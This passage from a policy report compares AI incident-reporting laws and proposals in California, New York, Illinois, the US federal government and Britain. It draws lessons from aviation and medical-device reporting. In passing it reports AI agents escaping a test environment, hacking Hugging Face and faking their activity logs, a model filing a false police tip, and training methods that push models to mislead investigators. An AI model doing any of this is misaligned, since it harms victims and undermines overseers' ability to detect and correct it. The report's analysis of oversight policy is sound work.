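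That is true but doesn't answer the objection. The question is whether California should be told when a developer's own models escape and attack somebody. Few people want the state to collect reports of every phishing email sent to an AI company. Legislators wrote in the findings at the start of SB 53 that reporting should let the government respond when dangerous new capabilities emerge. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, Singer and colleagues (2026) likewise describe its purpose as producing evidence about risks. They conclude that California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

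Cal OES's reading of the law is not final, because the Attorney General enforces the law and has opened an investigation into the breach. But a company that relied on that reading would not report a similar breach. According to Fischer and Presta, no AI breakout had clearly met the definition by 30 November.

Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. It is a better fit, because the agents acted on their own, critical controls failed, and SB 1047 did not require deception. But coverage would not have been automatic. The incident had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, and OpenAI could have argued that the breach revealed a danger without adding to it. Wiener is probably right, because agents loose on the internet with hacking skills and few safeguards are more dangerous than the same agents locked in a test environment.

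Newsom's office responded to the criticism by saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine who has to report. It does not have to review the definition of a critical safety incident, and Cal OES has no power to widen that definition by regulation, so the Legislature would have to do it. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had opposed the law but has since asked California to strengthen it.

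### New York, Illinois and Colorado

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and the final one on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendments brought the act closer to SB 53, with the same computing and revenue thresholds and similar definitions.

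New York's deadline is much tighter. A frontier developer has 72 hours from determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or from learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. New York thus combines almost the same deadline as SB 1047 with the definition from SB 53. Without the reasonable-belief wording, a company could put off "discovering" an incident until its internal investigation was over. OpenAI investigated for almost four weeks before it told Australia about the Medicare portal. New York's deadline would not allow that for a critical safety incident, but the Medicare case, in which no one was injured, would probably not be one.

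In New York, as in California, an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury shortens the deadline to 24 hours. A developer that alerts the police must still report to the state within 72 hours. Fines for large developers go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Reports in New York go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT opened an online portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register there by 1 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). New York exempts the reports from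 its public records law too. Its anonymised annual summaries start in January 2028.

The most important difference may be that DIGIT can write rules. It can add reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency, including rules on what companies must supply after a critical safety incident, so it could ask for the details that California's short form leaves out. It is less certain whether DIGIT could also require reports of events below the statutory threshold, and a developer might well challenge such a rule in court.

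Illinois's SB 315, which starts at the beginning of 2027, also sets a 72-hour deadline and uses essentially the same definition. The state's emergency management agency will administer it in consultation with the Attorney General, according to the consultancy KPMG.

| Law | Who receives reports or runs the system | Normal deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Attorney General | 72 hours | Vetoed in 2024 |
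| California SB 53 | Cal OES | 15 days | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | DIGIT | 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Emergency management agency | 72 hours | Starts at the beginning of 2027 |

A shorter reporting deadline makes no difference if an incident falls outside the definition. If OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face again in January 2027, the company's lawyers would have the same argument about catastrophic risk in all three states, but less time to resolve it.

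Colorado's AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205 of 2024, instead concerned algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how an automated system treats people because of traits such as race, sex or age. An employer or lender that discovered such discrimination by a high-risk system had 90 days to notify the state Attorney General, and developers had a similar duty. The law had no computing threshold. A biased hiring filter like the one in the European Commission's guidance would have been reportable in Colorado, but would not count as a critical safety incident in California. Legislators postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026 and kept working on a replacement, so the 90-day duty is better treated as an example of another approach than as a current rule.

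### Federal law

Some general federal rules can apply to AI incidents. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes the main ones. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Federal laws in areas such as healthcare and finance require certain companies to report breaches of personal information, and all 50 states have their own breach notification laws.

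These rules protect investors and people whose data has leaked. They leave out much of what AI agents did in 2026. An attack on a small company may be immaterial to the shareholders of a very large one, even if it alarms everyone else. Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks did not expose personal data. Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it.

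The AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, introduced in the House in 2024, would have directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to add AI flaws to its national vulnerability database and work on voluntary tracking of incidents. It would not have required companies to report anything, and it did not become law. A bill pending in Congress in September 2026 would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight.

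According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in the newsletter Transformer, three larger proposals were before Congress by 4 December: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies, so the government would depend less on companies choosing to report. Most of that act's measures would take 18 months to start.

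None of the three would override stronger state laws. This matters because the Trump administration has pushed for a single federal framework to replace differing state rules, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. SB 53 also allows Cal OES to let developers meet their state duty by following a federal reporting standard that is at least as strict, but no general federal reporting duty exists yet.

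The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, committing to four layers of controls and audits. The accord does not create a statutory duty to report, and Fischer and Presta treat it as part of the industry's growing self-governance.

In October, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during testing and internal use. US government agencies ran some of the sites. In July, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. The White House's AI task force responded to the disclosure by demanding that companies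 report such incidents immediately. But a White House demand is legally binding only if a statute, regulation or contract backs it. Anthropic would probably have broken no state or federal incident-reporting law if it had never disclosed the false tip.

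## How should a reporting system be designed?

A reporting system has to get people to report incidents they would often rather keep to themselves. Aviation and medicine have worked on this problem for decades. US rules in both fields require companies to report some events that hurt nobody, while the state AI laws mostly do not require this.

### Aviation and medical devices

Aircraft operators in the US must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of any accident that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. The same rule covers a short list of dangerous events, such as an in-flight fire or a flight control failure, even if the plane lands safely. The NTSB then investigates the cause, using flight recorders and outside experts, and recommends changes. It does not regulate airlines and cannot make anyone follow its recommendations.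 *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed nine safety-critical US industries and concluded that this arrangement makes companies more willing to cooperate, because they can take part without facing a regulator and get to see what investigators learn.

Smaller mistakes go to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which is voluntary and confidential. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which removes the names. With some exceptions, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cannot use a report to punish the person who filed it. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within 10 days, the FAA will usually also waive the fine or licence suspension. This gives a pilot who strays into the wrong airspace a personal reason to report it. Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations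 are not protected. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies more on mandatory reporting. A medical device manufacturer must report within 30 days if its product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that harmed nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The deadline is five working days if the manufacturer must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals have 10 working days to report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. They do not have to report malfunctions.

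Many device problems still go unreported. In 1986, Congress's audit office found that the FDA heard about fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals, and four years later Congress extended the reporting duty to hospitals. According to an estimate that Wei and Heim cite, manufacturers now file about 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database because the law requires them to.

Hospitals' reports of medical errors show how much a legal duty to report can matter. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) compares two systems covering New York. The state's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system collected 176 from the state over a similar period. The voluntary system concentrated on the gravest events, which explains part of this roughly sixtyfold difference, but probably not all of it.

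### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim divide the design of a reporting system into seven choices. Applied to NASA's system and to California's SB 53, they look like this:

| Choice | Options | NASA's ASRS | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Some of both |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims, others | Aviation workers, to NASA | Developers and the public, to Cal OES |
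| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety | Safety and some security |
| How far the danger has gone | Hazard, exposure to a hazard, near miss or harm | Mostly before harm | Mostly after harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | NASA warns the industry about hazards | Anonymised annual summaries and possible fines |

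A reporting system's goal, whether learning from incidents or holding companies accountable, constrains most of its other design choices. People are more candid when they won't be punished, but regulators can't hold a company accountable unless they know which company it was and can act against it. Wei and Heim found that few systems have both goals, and suggest running separate ones. California uses a single form for both.

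AI proposals borrow most often from NASA's incident reporting system. The Federation of American Scientists, for example, has published a proposal for a voluntary national AI reporting hub inspired partly by it. But the system did not transfer well even to railways. NASA runs a similar programme for them, but only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective.

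AI developers may be no keener than railway companies, since they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. Aviation's close cooperation between regulator and industry could also turn into regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the companies it oversees. Aviation incidents stay within one industry, whereas the same language model can cause harm in a bank, a hospital and a school.

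NASA's system also differs from company reporting in that most of its reports come from individuals, who want to keep their licences and may dislike how their employer runs things. A company reporting on its own model has lawyers, investors and a share price to think about. A closer AI equivalent would be a confidential channel for employees of AI developers, which would be worth having alongside a reporting duty on the companies.

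### Several ways to report

Dixon and Frase proposed a hybrid system for the US in their work for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Organisations would have to report certain incidents. Other individuals and groups could report voluntarily under clear guidelines, and a simple public channel would take reports from citizens, journalists and watchdogs. An independent agency modelled on transport safety boards would investigate the most significant cases. Mandatory reports would supply reliable data on known dangers, and the other channels would pick up events the law's drafters had not anticipated.

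Multiple channels also reduce dependence on a developer noticing its own incidents. For example, the FAA's main system for recording collisions between aircraft and wildlife draws on at least 10 others. Air traffic staff submit 7% of all reports and add information to another 7% that someone else had already reported. One study estimated that the combined system records 91% of such collisions involving commercial aircraft.

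Having many reporting channels causes confusion. Wei and Heim count at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements across 22 US federal agencies, some of them duplicates. Dixon and Frase propose that the federal government set minimum contents for every AI report and let individual agencies add to them. A single office that receives all reports would also help. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center accepts reports of everything from chemical spills to railway accidents and passes each one to the right agency. If Australia had had a similar office, OpenAI might not have sent its warning about the Medicare portal to a public inbox.

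### Britain's missing duty

Britain has no general duty to report AI incidents. Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting*, a 2024 paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned that the government was therefore likely to learn about new kinds of harm from the news. Regulators would collect some reports in their own sectors, but the department responsible for AI had no central, up-to-date overview of incidents. It could miss misbehaving AI agents, misuse of models to develop weapons, dangerous advice from AI companions, and failures in the government's own systems, such as wrongly cutting off someone's benefits.

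Shaffer Shane recommended that the government start by reporting incidents in its own use of AI, which it could do without regulating anyone. Shaffer Shane also recommended that it ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps were, and build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, perhaps with a pilot database.

Britain has made the most visible progress on responding to incidents. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a ministerial statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) described £115 million for two programmes, one of which will build a government team to respond to incidents involving AI agents. When the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, had its own incident in 2026, it stopped the tests, investigated and published the results. But a response team can only respond to incidents it hears about, and the institute relies on companies'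 goodwill. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting among ten critical gaps in the UK's framework and pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will disclose incidents.

The UK government wants an international agreement before a domestic law. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for G20 countries to agree in November 2027. One of its four parts would have developers tell governments and the public about risks and be "quick to report incidents", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The announcement does not define an incident, set a deadline for reporting or specify who would receive reports. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards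 before the G20 meets in Miami. Chatham House argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that the plan needs both the US and China. Getting both to agree could take a long time, and there is no timetable for a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

A separate Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament has not yet passed, would require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. This would help the government hear from victims, but it would not create a general duty for developers to report attacks by their own AI agents.

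### Reporting before anyone gets hurt

The breaches of 2026 produced more specific proposals. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from a research organisation that studies AI governance, recommends that policymakers:

1. require developers to report near misses
2. cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
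4. require more reliable ways to trace an AI agent to whoever is responsible for it
5. specify what data developers must preserve
6. test safe harbours, meaning legal protection for companies that report early and candidly
7. make developers plan fixes, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry

Near misses are valuable because they often have the same causes as disasters and are far more common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. By another estimate, near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. The ratio for AI is unknown, but an agent that escapes a test environment and then stops has exploited the same vulnerability as one that escapes and attacks a hospital, and engineers can learn about it from the first agent without the harm caused by the second.

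Mandatory reporting could overwhelm regulators with trivial reports. One way to avoid this is to require reports only of grave events and leave near misses voluntary, as an advocate quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* suggests. But developers would then decide whether to report an escaped agent, roughly as they do now.

Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law and AI, would instead require only a short form for most events and more detailed reporting for the gravest. They want developers to report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks: unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safeguards. Developers would always have to report the theft of a model or loss of control over one, even if it caused no harm. The number of reports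 should be manageable because only a handful of companies train frontier models.

The harder problem is drafting the legal duty. "Likely to change the government's understanding" is a good principle but a poor legal test, because a company can always say that it was not surprised. Vague duties make it easier for companies to argue that they don't have to report. When US car safety rules left it unclear which documents about defects manufacturers had to hand over, some manufacturers denied that their defects concerned safety. One of them later recalled cars for the defect it had disputed. Precise rules can fail too. Some states exempted encrypted data from their breach notification laws, and companies then stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

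Arnold and Llerena would let an agency refine the definition of a reportable incident by regulation as it learns which events matter. The FDA's malfunction rule is a starting point because it bases reporting on what would probably happen if the same failure occurred again. For AI, legislators would need to count unauthorised access to outside computers as a harm. Otherwise lawyers could argue that an incident like the Hugging Face breach need not be reported, because it injured no one and a repeat probably wouldn't either.

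### Models that nobody has released

Earlier reporting proposals focused on deployed systems. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), for example, covers only incidents that occur after deployment. The Hugging Face breach made that scope look too narrow because it involved an unreleased model.

A duty to report what happens in tests could lead companies to test less, or less rigorously, because a worrying result would trigger a report and an untested model would not. To counter this, Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company could not escape the duty by skipping them, and would let companies combine and anonymise some findings. They also favour regular reports over reports tied to each release, because tying reports to releases gives companies a reason to rush their assessments. California's regular summaries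 come with no minimum requirements for risk assessments, so companies still have an incentive to test less rigorously.

Regular reports would also reduce the amount of reporting needed during an emergency. Engineers trying to stop a runaway agent should not have to write a long account of it at the same time. They can send a brief notice first and the details after they have contained the incident.

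### Evidence and investigators

Investigators need records, so someone must decide to keep them before an incident happens. Aircraft carry flight recorders for this reason, and Dixon and Frase suggest exploring automatic data collection for AI. Leaving the decision to companies is risky because, as Wei and Heim found in the research on cybersecurity, some firms deliberately keep fewer records for fear of lawsuits. An AI agent's records would presumably need to include at least its instructions, its actions, the tools and accounts it could use, and any changes to its safeguards. The agent must not be able to edit these records, because OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs.

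Hugging Face could not tell whose model had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. If agents carried reliable identification, a victim could alert the developer directly, and the authorities could check whether the developer had reported the event. Identification would work best with careless developers, because a criminal would try to remove it and an agent that has escaped its controls might do so too.

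If investigations were independent, a company could not set the terms of its own review, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach. An investigator with legal powers could have asked about OpenAI's safeguards and its response. Arnold and Llerena argue that agencies need such powers because they cannot know in advance which details will matter. Arnold and Llerena also expect outside auditors to do some of the work, because few agencies have the necessary staff.

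Methods for investigating AI incidents are also less mature than those for investigating plane crashes. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, warn that some training methods give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise the problem. Investigators also lack agreed standards for analysing incidents. An AI version of the NTSB would have to develop its methods while handling its first cases.

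Arnold and Llerena argue that if information about a dangerous model stays in a state office with little authority, society bears the burden of reporting and gets little of the benefit. They want states to share reports with their governors and legislatures, and with the federal government where national security is at stake. The EU could also share some of what it receives with other countries, since the AI Act permits confidentiality agreements with them.

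Someone also has to act on the findings. New York used its hospital reports to write new rules against operating on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body, and such errors fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. These are small numbers over a single year, so chance may explain some of the fall. GovAI calls for checking that developers carry out their fixes, which goes beyond the NTSB's powers and would probably require a regulator.

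### Secrets and safe harbours

Companies worry that reports will expose trade secrets, and governments should worry that publishing technical details could help attackers. These concerns justify limiting who sees the details, but not withholding them from regulators. An agency could receive the full account, send technical details to companies with the same weakness, and publish the general lesson once those companies have fixed it. Arnold and Llerena want clear confidentiality rules for this, but they also object to state laws that restrict officials from sharing what they learn about internal use. Too much secrecy would also deny information to outside experts like those who worked out much of what the public knows about the Hugging Face breach.

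Fear of legal liability is one of the most common reasons people give for not reporting incidents. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, therefore recommends protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For voluntary schemes, it also suggests a kind of bond that developers would pay before joining and get back gradually as they participated in good faith.

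A safe harbour can easily become too generous. If reporting a break-in protected a developer from all its consequences, the victim would bear the losses from the developer's carelessness. It seems better to protect only the report. Prosecutors could not use an early, honest notice as evidence, but they could still use what they found independently, and victims could still sue. A company that concealed the incident or reported late would get no protection. It is uncertain whether developers would respond to this as aircraft pilots do, so GovAI's suggestion of a trial scheme is sensible.

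### Open models and other people's agents

Most of these ideas assume that a large developer runs the model or can at least monitor how people use it. That assumption fails for open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that such models could power a worm (a program that spreads itself between computers) that adapted its strategy to each new device. The model's developer would not see this happening, so it would have nothing to report.

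Matias and Zhang argue that the computing power used in training, which New York's RAISE Act uses to decide who must report, is the wrong measure of danger. They would instead consider how independently an agent acts, which tools it can use and where it operates. They would also extend reporting along the whole supply chain, from the company that trains a model to those that build and deploy agents with it.

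They are right about the gap, but filling it would again produce too many reports. Meta's agent system, Muse, gained more than four million users within weeks of its September release, and few of them have compliance departments. It would be more practical to put the duty on companies that build, sell or host agents and give everyone else an easy way to report. For a worm, the only useful reports would come from victims and security researchers, because whoever released it would be unlikely to report it.
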